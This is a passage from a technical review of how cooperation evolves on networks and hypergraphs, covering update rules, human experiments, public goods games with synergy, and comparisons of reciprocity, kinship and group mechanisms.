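Whether a sparse network helps cooperation therefore depends on how behaviour spreads as well as on the number of neighbours. In animals, it matters whether success mainly affects births or deaths, and whether individuals compete for a particular vacant place. In people, it matters whether they consider all their neighbours before copying one or compare themselves with only one.

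### When structure hurts cooperation

In the snowdrift game, a player does best by doing the opposite of their partner, which tends to break up clusters of cooperators. Hauert and Doebeli reported in 2004 that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in this game.

Ohtsuki and colleagues' general formulas show that the effect again depends on the update rule. In a large well-mixed population, a lone shoveller's chance of taking over is greater than 1/N if b is more than 1.25 times c. If everyone has four neighbours, the same condition requires b to be more than 1.36 times c under birth-death updating, but only 1.01 times c under death-birth updating. With b = 1.3 and c = 1, fixed neighbours therefore turn selection against a lone shoveller under birth-death updating but not under death-birth updating.

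### Hubs and close friends

In real networks, some people have many more neighbours than others. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the exact condition for any network under weak selection and death-birth updating. Start at an individual, chosen with probability proportional to the total strength of its ties, and take n random steps along the network. Then trace the ancestry of the individuals at the two ends back until the lines meet. Let t_n be the average time this takes. The shorter it is, the more likely the two are to share a strategy. If t_3 is greater than t_1, selection favours cooperation when

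b/c > t_2/(t_3 − t_1)

The formula compares a cooperator with competitors two steps away. She gets help from neighbours one step away, while the competitors get help from their own neighbours, who are three steps away from her. If both sets of neighbours are equally likely to share her strategy, she gets no more help than her competitors do.

Cooperation is never favoured on a star, where a hub is linked to everyone else and the others are linked only to the hub. When the hub dies, the outer players compete for its place. They all got the same help from the hub, so cooperators always earn c less than defectors. When an outer player dies, the hub fills the place regardless of what it earned.

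Small changes to a network can greatly alter the b/c at which selection favours cooperation. If we link the hubs of two large stars, selection favours cooperation when b/c is above 2.5. When the hub of a star of defectors dies, the hub of a star of cooperators can compete for its place. That hub earns almost b − c on average, while the defectors around the empty place earn nothing. In a large wheel, which is a star whose outer players are also linked in a ring, the threshold is about 7.7. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) finds that wheels of eight or fewer players can't support cooperation in the donation game at all.

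Allen and colleagues also calculated the threshold for 1.3 million randomly generated networks of 100 to 150 individuals. Cooperation was possible in 71% of them. In those networks, b/c always had to exceed the average number of neighbours, often by a lot.

Close ties can make cooperation much easier. Suppose everyone in a large population has five partners. Cooperation requires b/c above 5 if all ties are equally strong, but only above 1.9 if each person has one tie ten times as strong as each of the other four. Close partners interact more often and copy each other more often, so they tend to share a strategy and help each other. Networks of zebras and wild asses that included every observed association behaved like well-mixed populations, but networks that emphasized close ties could support cooperation.

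Whether hubs help cooperation depends partly on whether people compare total earnings or average earnings per neighbour when choosing whom to copy. With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator with 20 cooperating neighbours earns 40 in total, while one with two earns 4. If people compare totals, they readily copy a successful hub. A cooperating hub then earns more as its neighbours become cooperators, while a defecting hub earns less as its neighbours become defectors. If people compare averages, both cooperators earn 2 per neighbour, so the hub is no more likely to be copied.

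The effect of uneven networks also depends on the strength of selection. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* cites work showing that uneven networks greatly help cooperators under strong selection. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite under weak selection in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*. Of the three types of network they compared, each with about four neighbours per person, the type with large hubs had the highest b/c threshold for cooperation. The threshold fell when individuals counted their neighbours' success partly as their own, and rose when they mildly resented it. One person's attitude mattered most when that person was a hub.

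Hubs also hinder cooperation less if they spend little time with each neighbour. Allen, Lippner and Nowak considered networks in which everyone spends the same total time interacting. A person who spends 70% of her time with one friend and 10% with each of three others has, in effect, about 1.9 neighbours. In one network of 30 people, the average person had 5.6 neighbours, but cooperation was about as easy as if everyone had 2.5.

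### When the network changes

People don't see the same neighbours every day. In *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, Zhao, Zhou and Li (2026) modelled players who always play with the same neighbours but can observe and copy only those they are currently in contact with. They took the contacts from records of an office building, a high school and a village. In all three, cooperation needed a lower benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) than when players could always observe the same people. The required ratio was lower when there were fewer contacts in each period.

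On a small grid where everyone played with eight neighbours, b/c had to exceed 20.4 for cooperation to be favoured. This threshold stayed the same when everyone could observe four neighbours instead of eight, but it fell when some players could observe many neighbours and others only a few. It therefore fell because some players had much more information than others, rather than because players had less information overall.

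Uneven networks usually make cooperation harder under weak selection, although this result makes inequality between people look helpful. The results differ because Zhao and colleagues varied only whom players could copy and kept their game partners fixed. If the partners change too, frequent changes can raise the threshold or prevent selection from ever favouring cooperation. One likely reason is that cooperators lose their cooperating neighbours before they can benefit much from them.

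### What people do on fixed networks

Most early experiments found that fixed neighbours made little difference to human cooperation. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen and colleagues (2010) found that people with four fixed neighbours on a grid cooperated no more than people whose neighbours kept changing. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, cooperation on a grid fell to a low level but did not disappear. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people play a public goods game on five different networks, and found no significant differences in average contributions. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) concluded that network structure has little effect on whether people cooperate.

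Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* that most of these experiments did not meet the condition b/c > k. For prisoner's dilemmas that are not donation games, the equivalent of b/c is (T + R − S − P)/(T + P − R − S).

| Experiment | b/c or equivalent | Neighbours (k) | Is b/c above k? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | no |
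| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | no |
| *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* | 5.67 | 8 | no |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 5.67 | 4 | yes |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, uneven network | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | yes |

Rand and colleagues then ran two experiments. Each player had a position on a ring, with one, two or three neighbours on each side. In each round, players could spend 10 points per neighbour to give each neighbour b points. They had to treat all their neighbours the same, and after each round they saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

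In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high when players kept their places but declined when the experimenters shuffled them every round. In the second experiment, 1,163 people played 15 rounds online in groups of about 24, with b/c and k each set to 2, 4 or 6. In the second half of the game, cooperation held steady where b/c was above k and kept falling otherwise. Shuffling again made cooperation decline, even with b/c above k.

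Clusters of cooperators formed only on fixed networks where b/c was above k. On those networks, defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators, though they clearly did in the other conditions. Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) did not find the same overall pattern in the language models they tested in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*.

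Given these results, low benefits plausibly explain many of the earlier failures, but not Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' result. Rand and colleagues note that this study ran each network only once and that its players were high-school students, who may have experimented more. They also discuss an experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel in which cooperation didn't last even though b/c was 5 and k was 4. Its players didn't know the payoffs in advance, which also encourages experimentation. Both explanations are reasonable, but Rand and colleagues proposed them after the results were known.

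Their own experiments also don't establish that k is the exact threshold. Players could keep their current behaviour, which resembles the update rule that requires b/c to exceed k + 2. Of the three combinations with b/c above k, only b/c = 6 with two neighbours exceeds k + 2. The other two equal k + 2, and the main tests pooled all three.

### Do people copy successful neighbours?

People in the experiments showed little sign of copying neighbours who earned more, as the theory assumes they do. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that people were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had done so in the previous round. Their neighbours' earnings didn't seem to matter. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012), Grujić, Röhl and colleagues analysed the choices of 400 people on square grids, in 15 groups with fixed neighbours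 and 10 with changing ones. People changed their behaviour in the same way in both, but this wasn't the way assumed in the popular models where structure helps cooperation.

People also try things none of their neighbours are doing. In Rand and colleagues' online experiment, defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation about 16% of the time. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time where b/c was above k, and 14.1% of the time elsewhere. The switches to defection are especially harmful because they break up clusters. If 5.1% of choices were random, b/c would in theory have to exceed 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four. All three successful combinations met this stricter condition.

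Rand and colleagues suggest that the rule predicted people's behaviour, even if they don't copy high earners, because people may cooperate as long as they don't lose by it. When b/c is above k, help from one cooperating neighbour covers the cost of cooperating. With two neighbours and b = 60, for example, a cooperator pays 20 points and gets 60 from one cooperating neighbour. With four neighbours and b = 20, she pays 40 and needs two cooperating neighbours to break even.

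People might also learn from their own earnings. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* simulated 100 players who learned this way for 50 rounds. With two neighbours each, they cooperated more on fixed networks than on shuffled ones when b/c was 6, but not when it was 2. People show a similar pattern in experiments. Because this kind of learning can also produce the pattern, the experiments support the prediction better than the theory behind it.

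### Structure or repetition?

Players with fixed neighbours also meet the same people again, so they can use direct reciprocity. Shuffling removes both the clusters and the repeated meetings, so comparing fixed and shuffled networks can't separate the effects of the two.

Rand and colleagues argue that repetition can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation declined in many other experiments with fixed neighbours. But repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation even between pairs, and it works better when mutual cooperation is more valuable. Rand and colleagues found that whether b/c exceeded k still mattered when they controlled for b/c. However, the number of neighbours could also affect reciprocity, because someone with six neighbours who stops helping in order to punish one defector also punishes the other five.

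A better test would give everyone the same number of fixed neighbours and vary only how they are linked. For example, researchers could compare a large ring with separate groups of three, where everyone would have two neighbours and meet them equally often in both cases. If people copy successful neighbours, cooperation should do better on the ring when b/c is well above 2, because selection never favours cooperation within a group of three. If people mainly reciprocate, cooperation should do at least as well in the groups of three, where a player's two neighbours also know each other's behaviour.

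Suri and Watts made a similar comparison, with networks ranging from separate, fully linked groups to a random network in which everyone had five neighbours. Contributions hardly differed across the networks. But the benefits in their game were too low for network reciprocity to work on any of them, so we still need the same test with higher benefits.

### When players choose their neighbours

Cooperation is easier to sustain when people can choose whom to interact with. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011), the benefit-to-cost ratio was 2, below the average of 3.25 neighbours per player, so fixed ties should not have been enough to sustain cooperation. Cooperation failed when players could rarely change their ties, but stayed high when they could change them often. Players tended to drop defectors and form new ties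 with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

Being able to move away from defectors helps cooperators less than being able to cut ties with them. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, let people move around a grid with empty spaces and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds because those at the edges stopped tolerating defectors. Moving changes a player's whole neighbourhood and doesn't stop a defector from following, whereas cutting a tie removes one defector and leaves the player's other relationships intact.

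Changing ties helps cooperation when the changes depend on how people behave. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison models, where ties change regardless of behaviour, frequent changes can undermine cooperation. But players who choose their ties must know what others have done, so cooperation then depends on this information as well as on the network.

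## Interactions in groups of three or more

Cutting ties with a defector punishes only that defector. People who work in groups often can't withhold cooperation from one member alone. Suppose villagers maintain a channel that waters everyone's fields. If one of them stops digging because a neighbour never digs, the neighbours who do dig also get less water.

Researchers usually model such projects as a public goods game. Each of ℓ players decides whether to contribute c. Each contribution produces a benefit b, which all ℓ players share equally, including those who contributed nothing. Here b is the total benefit of one contribution, whereas in the donation game it is what one partner receives. The table shows a player's earnings in a group of three when b = 2 and c = 1.

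| | Neither partner contributes | One partner contributes | Both partners contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | −0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

A contributor gets back b/ℓ, or 0.67, from her own contribution, so contributing lowers her earnings by 0.33 whatever the others do. The group as a whole gains whenever b is greater than c. The game is therefore a dilemma when b/c is between 1 and ℓ.

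### Why reciprocity weakens in groups

Suppose Ann and Ben contribute in this group and Dan never does. If Ann stops contributing, Dan and Ben each earn 0.67 less per round. Ben's payoff falls to −0.33, so he will probably stop too. Ann could keep contributing instead, but if everyone tolerates one defector, each player gains by being that defector.

We can calculate how much harder this makes reciprocity. Suppose reciprocators contribute in the first round, and afterwards only if everyone contributed in the round before. One permanent defector then ends cooperation after a single round. If reciprocators make up a share x of the population and groups form at random, they earn more than defectors when

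x^(ℓ−1) × (b − c) × w/(1 − w) > c − b/ℓ

The left side is a reciprocator's expected gain from later rounds, which she gets only if all ℓ − 1 other members reciprocate. The right side is what she gives up by contributing in the first round. The table uses b = 1.5 and c = 1.

| Group size | w needed when everyone reciprocates | Share of reciprocators needed when w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 5.6% |
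| 3 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 83% |

Once everyone reciprocates, a group of ten can resist defectors at a moderate w. But reciprocity is very hard to start in a large group, because a single defector can spoil it. Mistakes also do more damage. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, a group of ten has a 37% chance of completing ten rounds without a mistake, compared with 82% for a pair.

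Groups can avoid this problem if members have a way to respond to each person separately. In one experiment Milinski reviews, a helping game that allowed this kept contributions high.

### Why some groups need a hypergraph

If Ann, Ben and Carla all have ties to one another, a network doesn't show whether they form one group of three or three separate pairs. The usual solution is to treat each player and all her neighbours as a group. A player with four neighbours then belongs to five groups, four of them centred on someone else, and shares groups with people she has no tie to. Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks*, object that this leaves unclear who is in each group, which players need to know to use reciprocity or reputation.

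Some group payoffs also can't be split into a sum of payoffs from pairwise games. For example, three people might be able to move a piano only if all three lift. In pairwise games, each cooperating partner adds the same amount to a player's earnings, so if two helpers add 6, one adds 3. But one helper adds nothing when moving the piano, because the job takes three people.

A hypergraph solves both problems by listing the groups themselves. Each group, called a hyperedge, can have any number of members. For example:

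- Ann, Ben and Carla run a market stall.
- Carla, Dan and Eve share an allotment.
- Ann and Dan share a car.

Carla belongs to two groups, so her degree k is 2, although she has four partners. Ben's degree is 1. Interactions among three or more players at once, like those at the stall, are called higher-order interactions.

### The threshold for cooperation

*Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* analyses large populations in which everyone belongs to k groups of ℓ members. Selection is weak, and players use death-birth updating, in which a player who gives up her strategy copies someone from her groups, favouring people who earn more and those who share several groups with her.

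In the group version of the donation game, a cooperator loses c in each of her groups and gives b to every other member. Selection favours cooperation if b/c > k, whatever the group size, for the same reason as in pairs.

In larger groups, each contribution must still produce a larger total benefit, because every other member must receive b. If each player belongs to two groups and c = 1, the total must exceed 4 in a group of three and 18 in a group of ten. This game doesn't need a hypergraph, since it is equivalent to pairwise donation games in which each player has k(ℓ − 1) neighbours and donates to each at a cost of c/(ℓ − 1).

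The public goods game can be different, because a second contribution may add more or less than the first. Let the first contribution in a group produce b, the second δb and the third δ²b. Contributions reinforce each other if δ is above 1, which is called synergy, and have diminishing returns if δ is below 1. In groups of three, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N if

b/c > 36k²(2k − 1) / {(k + 1)[δ²(4k² + 3) + δ(8k² − 6) + 3(2k − 1)²]}

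When every contribution produces the same amount, δ is 1. The expression in square brackets then adds up to 24k² − 12k, or 12k(2k − 1), and most of the formula cancels:

b/c > 3k/(k + 1)

If everyone belongs to two groups, b/c must exceed 2. The threshold rises towards 3 as k grows, and 3 is also the threshold in a well-mixed population.

The donation rule gives the same condition. A contribution is worth b/3 to each partner and costs the contributor c − b/3 after subtracting her own share of the benefit, so the rule requires b/3 > k(c − b/3), which rearranges to the condition above. For groups of any size ℓ, the threshold is ℓk/(k + 1). *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions* (Guo, Meng and Li, 2025) also derives this threshold.

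| Group size | 2 groups per player | 4 groups per player | 10 groups per player | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.6 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.73 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 4 | 4.55 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 8 | 9.09 | 10 |

Cooperation is therefore easier when individuals belong to only a few groups. It is harder in larger groups because contributors get back a smaller share of what they produce, assuming the total benefit b stays the same as the group grows. But if a good is like a lighthouse, which gives each ship the same benefit however many ships use it, b grows with the group and group size doesn't affect the threshold.

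Many papers report the return needed for cooperation as b/(ℓc) instead of b/c, where c is a member's contribution, b is the total benefit it produces, and ℓ is the group size. Dividing by group size can make large groups look more favorable to cooperation. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, found that the required b/(ℓc) could be lower in larger groups on sparse hypergraphs. But if the required ratio is 0.9, a contribution of 1 must produce 2.7 in a group of three and 4.5 in a group of five.

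### What synergy adds

The next table applies the formula for groups of three to different values of δ.

| δ | 2 groups per player | 4 groups per player | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.22 | 3.59 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 2.18 |

Synergy lowers the threshold in every column, including the last, where there is no network structure. In a well-mixed population, raising δ from 1 to 1.5 lowers the threshold from 3 to 2.18. Limiting each player to two groups lowers it further, to 1.32, and only this further reduction is due to network structure.

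Synergy also raises the group's total output. When δ is 1.5, three contributors produce 4.75b instead of 3b. If we reduce b so that a full group produces the same as it would without synergy, synergy no longer helps. The average output per contributor must then exceed 2.1 times c when each player belongs to two groups, compared with 2 without synergy, and 3.45 times c in a well-mixed population, compared with 3. Cooperation is harder to start because a lone contributor produces less.

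With synergy, the game may also stop being a strict dilemma. When δ is 1.5, a player whose two partners both contribute adds 2.25b to the group's output and gets back 0.75b, so she gains by contributing if b/c is above 1.33. If neither partner contributes, she gets back b/3, so b/c must be above 3 for her to gain. Between these values the game is a stag hunt. With diminishing returns, it can become a snowdrift game, in which a player gains by contributing only when few others do.

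### Do groups make cooperation easier than pairs?

Guo and colleagues compare three ways of playing with the same neighbours and conclude that higher-order interactions always have the lowest threshold. The table gives the published thresholds for large populations in which everyone belongs to two groups of three and so has four neighbours. The last column, calculated from these thresholds, shows how much others must gain for each unit the cooperator gives up, net of what she gets back.

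| How the players interact | b/c must exceed | Gain to others per unit given up |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise donation games | 4 | 4 |
| Public goods games in each player's whole neighbourhood | 3.57 | 10 |
| Public goods games in the two groups of three | 2 | 4 |

The advantage of groups of three over pairs comes from how the two games define b and c. In the donation game, c is everything a cooperator gives up. In the public goods game at the threshold, a contributor puts in 1 and gets 0.67 back, so she gives up only 0.33. Her two partners gain 1.33 between them, which is four times what she gives up, the same ratio as in pairs. Guo and colleagues' formula for converting between the two games implies that groups and pairs also have the same ratio on other hypergraphs where every player belongs to the same number of groups and all groups are the same size, if the pairwise ties reflect how many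 groups two people share.

When a player contributes to a group centred on her neighbour, some of the benefit goes to people two steps away, who compete with her to be copied. Cooperation therefore needs a larger benefit when people play in overlapping neighbourhoods than in two separate groups of three.

### Whom players compare

*A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the threshold also depends on where people look for someone to copy. In its model, a player samples some of her groups, consults some members of each, and is more likely to copy those who earned more. *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) considers players who may also judge whole groups. The table applies both papers' formulas to large populations in which everyone belongs to two groups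 of three and δ is 1.

| A player who reconsiders her behaviour | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|
| Consults members of only one group | 3 |
| Consults everyone in both groups, but may keep her own behaviour | 2.25 |
| Consults everyone in both groups | 2 |
| Consults one member of each group | 1.8 |
| Favours the more successful group, then copies a random member of it | 1.5 |

Under the first rule, cooperators do no better on the hypergraph than in a well-mixed population. Cooperators and defectors in the same group receive equal shares of its output, and the defectors also benefit from the contributions of the cooperators they compete with. Players who consult both groups can compare someone from a cooperative group with someone from an uncooperative one. Under the rule in the last row, defectors have no advantage within the group because players copy its members regardless of what each one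 earned.

These differences explain why some simulations find little effect of structure. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated 1,000 players on random hypergraphs with groups of two to five. Each player compared herself with the highest earner in one of her groups. The results approached those of a well-mixed population as the number of groups increased, though cooperation could appear at somewhat lower benefits when there were few groups. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026), players compared themselves with one random group member. When everyone belonged to the same number of groups, the outcome was again close to that of a well-mixed population.

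Hubs, the players who belong to many groups, hindered cooperation in the first study and helped it in the second. One likely reason is that players compared average earnings per game in the first study and total earnings in the second. Comparing total earnings also favours cooperating hubs on ordinary networks. Llabrés and colleagues also found that cooperation spread at lower benefits when the first cooperators, 5% of the population, were hubs than when they belonged to few groups.

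Groups can also affect what people copy when people count how many members do something. In *Hyperedge approximation*, cooperation spreads less easily when players are especially drawn to the majority in a group, because cooperators start out rare. A preference for rare behaviour helps cooperation spread.

### When groups share members

Two groups may share one member or nearly all their members. Suppose couples live around a large ring, and each couple forms one group of four with the couple on its left and another with the couple on its right. Everyone then belongs to two groups, which share two members. The formulas of Guo and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues both give a threshold of 2.4 when players consult everyone in their groups. The threshold would be 2.67 if a player's two groups shared only that player.

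Overlap between groups helps cooperation for the same reason that close ties help it in a network of pairs. Partners in a couple meet in both groups and copy each other more often than they copy anyone else.

Guo and colleagues show that, in large, symmetric populations, ℓk/(k + 1) is the highest possible threshold for a given group size and number of groups per player. The earlier table therefore describes the arrangement of groups least favourable to cooperation under that copying rule.

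### Sudden shifts to cooperation

A small change can turn a population of defectors into one that mostly cooperates. Some of the strongest claims about higher-order interactions concern these abrupt transitions, which don't require a hypergraph. In a well-mixed population playing in groups of three with δ = 1.5 and b/c = 2, cooperation takes over if more than 45% of players cooperate at the start, and otherwise defection does, as is usual in a stag hunt.

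*Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues, 2023) mixes two-player prisoner's dilemmas with three-player games. Mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, defecting against cooperators 1.5, and cooperating alone −0.5. The three-player game has two more payoffs, for cooperating or defecting when one partner cooperates and the other defects. In the games that produce an abrupt transition to cooperation, cooperating pays more in this situation. Two cooperators and one defector then form a Nash equilibrium, so cooperation can survive even without network structure.

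In the main example, the player gains 2.5 by cooperating. Cooperation can then persist if more than a third of all games have three players. When half do, the population settles at 79% cooperators if it starts above 21%. These figures come from equations for a well-mixed population. Simulations on random hypergraphs of 1,000 players matched the equations closely, so the change in payoffs explains the result.

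A gain of 2.5 is also hard to reconcile with an ordinary social dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1 and mutual defection gives 0, so a gain above 1 means that a cooperator does worse with two cooperating partners than with one, or that a defector does worse with one than with none. If we rule out both possibilities, the gain can be at most 1, and at least two thirds of games must have three players for cooperation to persist.

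Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, exclude such payoffs. They distinguish strong dilemmas, where defecting always gives the higher payoff, from relaxed ones, where a player with one cooperating and one defecting partner gets more by cooperating. They also scale the payoffs so that a game with two partners at once is worth as much as two separate games. Each of their 1,500 players has four neighbours in pairwise games and belongs to two groups of three. Players can behave differently in pairs and in groups, and may copy someone's behaviour in one setting when choosing how to act in the other.

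When players copied group behavior only in groups and pair behavior only in pairs, the payoffs in the more relaxed dilemmas led to cooperation in groups and defection in pairs. When players also copied between the two settings, cooperation could spread from groups to pairs. It spread most easily when players met the same people in both settings, and sometimes everyone ended up cooperating.

In strong dilemmas, only 10% to 20% of players usually cooperated, even with frequent copying between settings, though very high overlap helped somewhat more. These figures may overstate how well cooperation lasts, because the program returned the simulation to an earlier state whenever everyone in one setting came to behave alike.

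Mixing group sizes can also create new outcomes when returns diminish in one size and increase in the other. Llabrés and colleagues show that a well-mixed population can then end up with either full cooperation or a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors, depending on where it starts. But at the benefit levels where this mixture first appears, a lone contributor in a pair already gets back more than she contributes, so cooperators can start to spread without network structure.

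Rao and Huang (2026), in *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games*, isolated the effect of structure by keeping the payoffs and the number of games fixed and changing only who formed groups of three. In one version, the members of every group also played one another in pairs. In the other, groups formed at random. When returns increased with the number of contributors, random groups usually led to either almost full cooperation or almost full defection. When group members also played in pairs, many simulations ended with intermediate levels of cooperation.

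Tightly connected groups helped small clusters of cooperators survive but kept them from spreading through the population. Randomly reassigning about a fifth of the groups was enough to restore much of the all-or-nothing pattern. The game itself, however, was more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. Near the transition, each contribution of 1 to a pairwise game returned about 1.4 to the contributor herself, so contributing could leave a player better off overall when enough of her partners also contributed.

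### What people do in groups

None of these hypergraph studies tested its predictions in experiments with people. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues did analyze data on coauthorship in 13 physics journals, and estimated that the return relative to group size peaked at three authors in *Physical Review Letters* and five in *Physical Review Applied*. But they inferred these returns by assuming that scientists choose group sizes in proportion to the benefits they expect, and that those who do less than their share earn as much as those who do more. The estimates therefore don't show whether group structure makes people cooperate.

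Experiments on group size fit the distinction between a fixed benefit and one that grows with the group. In 1988 the economists R. Mark Isaac and James Walker compared groups of four and ten. Contributions depended mainly on how much people got back from what they gave, and larger groups did not contribute less when this return was the same. With the same return per person, a contribution produces more in total in a larger group, as with the lighthouse.

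Suri and Watts's public goods experiment is probably the closest test of how connections between groups affect cooperation. Contributions hardly differed across networks, but the benefits were too low for network reciprocity to work.

A better test would place everyone in two groups of three and make each contribution of 1 produce 2.5. Some participants would see what everyone in both groups did and earned, and others would see this for only one group at a time. If people copy successful partners, those who see both groups should cooperate more, because 2.5 is above their threshold of 2 but below the others' threshold of 3. The earlier experiments on networks give reason to doubt this, since participants showed little sign of copying high earners.

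## Which mechanism answers which assumption, and how they combine

The table matches each mechanism with the assumption it relaxes. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) derives the five conditions from simple models.

| Mechanism | Assumption it relaxes | What players must know about a partner | Condition | Can rare cooperators spread among defectors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
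| Repeated encounters | One-shot | What the partner did to them before | w > c/b | No |
| Reputation | Anonymous | What the partner did to others | q > c/b | No |
| Fixed neighbours | Well-mixed | Nothing | b/c > k | Yes |
| Kinship | Well-mixed, or anonymous if relatives recognize each other | Nothing, if relatives stay close together | r > c/b | Yes |
| Group competition | Well-mixed | Nothing | b/c > 1 + n/m | Yes |

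Here w is the chance of another round with the same partner, q the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, k the number of neighbours and r the relatedness between helper and recipient. In the last row, n is the maximum group size and m the number of groups. The condition for fixed neighbours holds only under some ways of copying, such as death-birth updating. The last column applies to large populations, because reciprocators in small ones can become common by luck.

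### Temptation and exploitation

Splitting the prisoner's dilemma into two parts, as Ito and Tanimoto (2018) do in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, helps explain why only some mechanisms can start cooperation. The temptation to exploit a cooperator, T − R, is what a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates. The loss from being exploited, P − S, is what a player gives up by cooperating with someone who defects. Cooperators resist defectors if the temptation is negative, and they spread among defectors if the loss is negative.

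Taylor and Nowak describe each mechanism as a change to the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. The next table shows the changed payoffs for b = 3 and c = 1. In the middle column, players know a partner's reputation half the time. In the last column, they meet their own type half the time, as full siblings might, and otherwise a random member of the population.

| Average earnings | One-shot, anonymous, well-mixed | Reputation, q = 0.5 | Siblings, r = 0.5 |
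|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator among cooperators (R) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rare cooperator among defectors (S) | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare defector among cooperators (T) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Defector among defectors (P) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Temptation (T − R)** | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Loss from exploitation (P − S)** | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The last two columns differ only in what a rare cooperator earns. With reputations, the best she can do is refuse to help any defector, which earns her 0, the same as the defectors around her. A cooperator with siblings earns 2 in half her meetings and loses 1 in the other half, so she does better than the defectors.

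Repetition with w = 0.5 has the same effect as reputation with q = 0.5, except that all payoffs double because pairs play two rounds on average. Nowak shows that the payoffs under group competition match those for relatives with r = m/(m + n), so 100 groups of up to 100 members would give the same result as full siblings. Fixed neighbours also reduce both parts. With four neighbours and death-birth updating, each falls from 1 to 0.4 when b = 3, and to −0.4 when b = 5.

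Ito and Tanimoto originally concluded that reputation and repetition change the dilemma in different ways. They withdrew this in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’* (2020) after finding an error in their calculation. They now say that repetition and reputation weaken only the temptation, while the other three mechanisms weaken both the temptation and the loss. That is slightly too strong, because their formula implies that repetition also shrinks the loss relative to the gain from mutual cooperation. Repetition halves this relative loss at w = 0.5, but does not remove it at any w below 1.

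They also call repetition and reputation "originators" of cooperation and the other mechanisms "boosters", but the payoffs suggest nearly the opposite. Repetition and reputation turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which defection remains stable, so something else has to start cooperation.

### How a little assortment starts reciprocity

Outside models, several mechanisms usually operate at once. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (2024) notes that most studies of who helps whom find that kinship is an important predictor, and that reciprocity and reputation matter about as much.

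Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, combined assortment with reciprocity. In their model, players meet their own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. They know a partner's strategy with probability w, which has the same effect on average payoffs per round as a continuation probability of w. Rare tit-for-tat players then spread among defectors if

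r(b − c) > (1 − r)(1 − w)c

The left side is what a tit-for-tat player gains from her own type, and the right side is what she loses to defectors. The table gives the assortment needed when b = 3 and c = 1.

| w | r needed to spread among defectors | r needed to resist defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 20% | none |
| 0.9 | 4.8% | none |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | none |

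Repetition and assortment work well together because repetition raises what two tit-for-tat players gain from meeting, and assortment makes them meet even while tit-for-tat is rare. When w is 0.9, a rare tit-for-tat player needs only one in 21 of her partners to also play tit-for-tat (the 4.8% in the table).

In the donation game without repetition, the same r is enough to start cooperation and to protect it, because the temptation and the loss are equal. This isn't true of every prisoner's dilemma. In one of Ale and colleagues' examples, a cleared road is worth 1.2 to each of two drivers, and clearing it takes effort worth 1.5, which they split if both shovel. By the paper's formulas, shovellers can spread when r is above 40%, but they take over only when it is above 62.5%. Between those values, the population settles into a mixture of drivers who shovel and drivers who don't.

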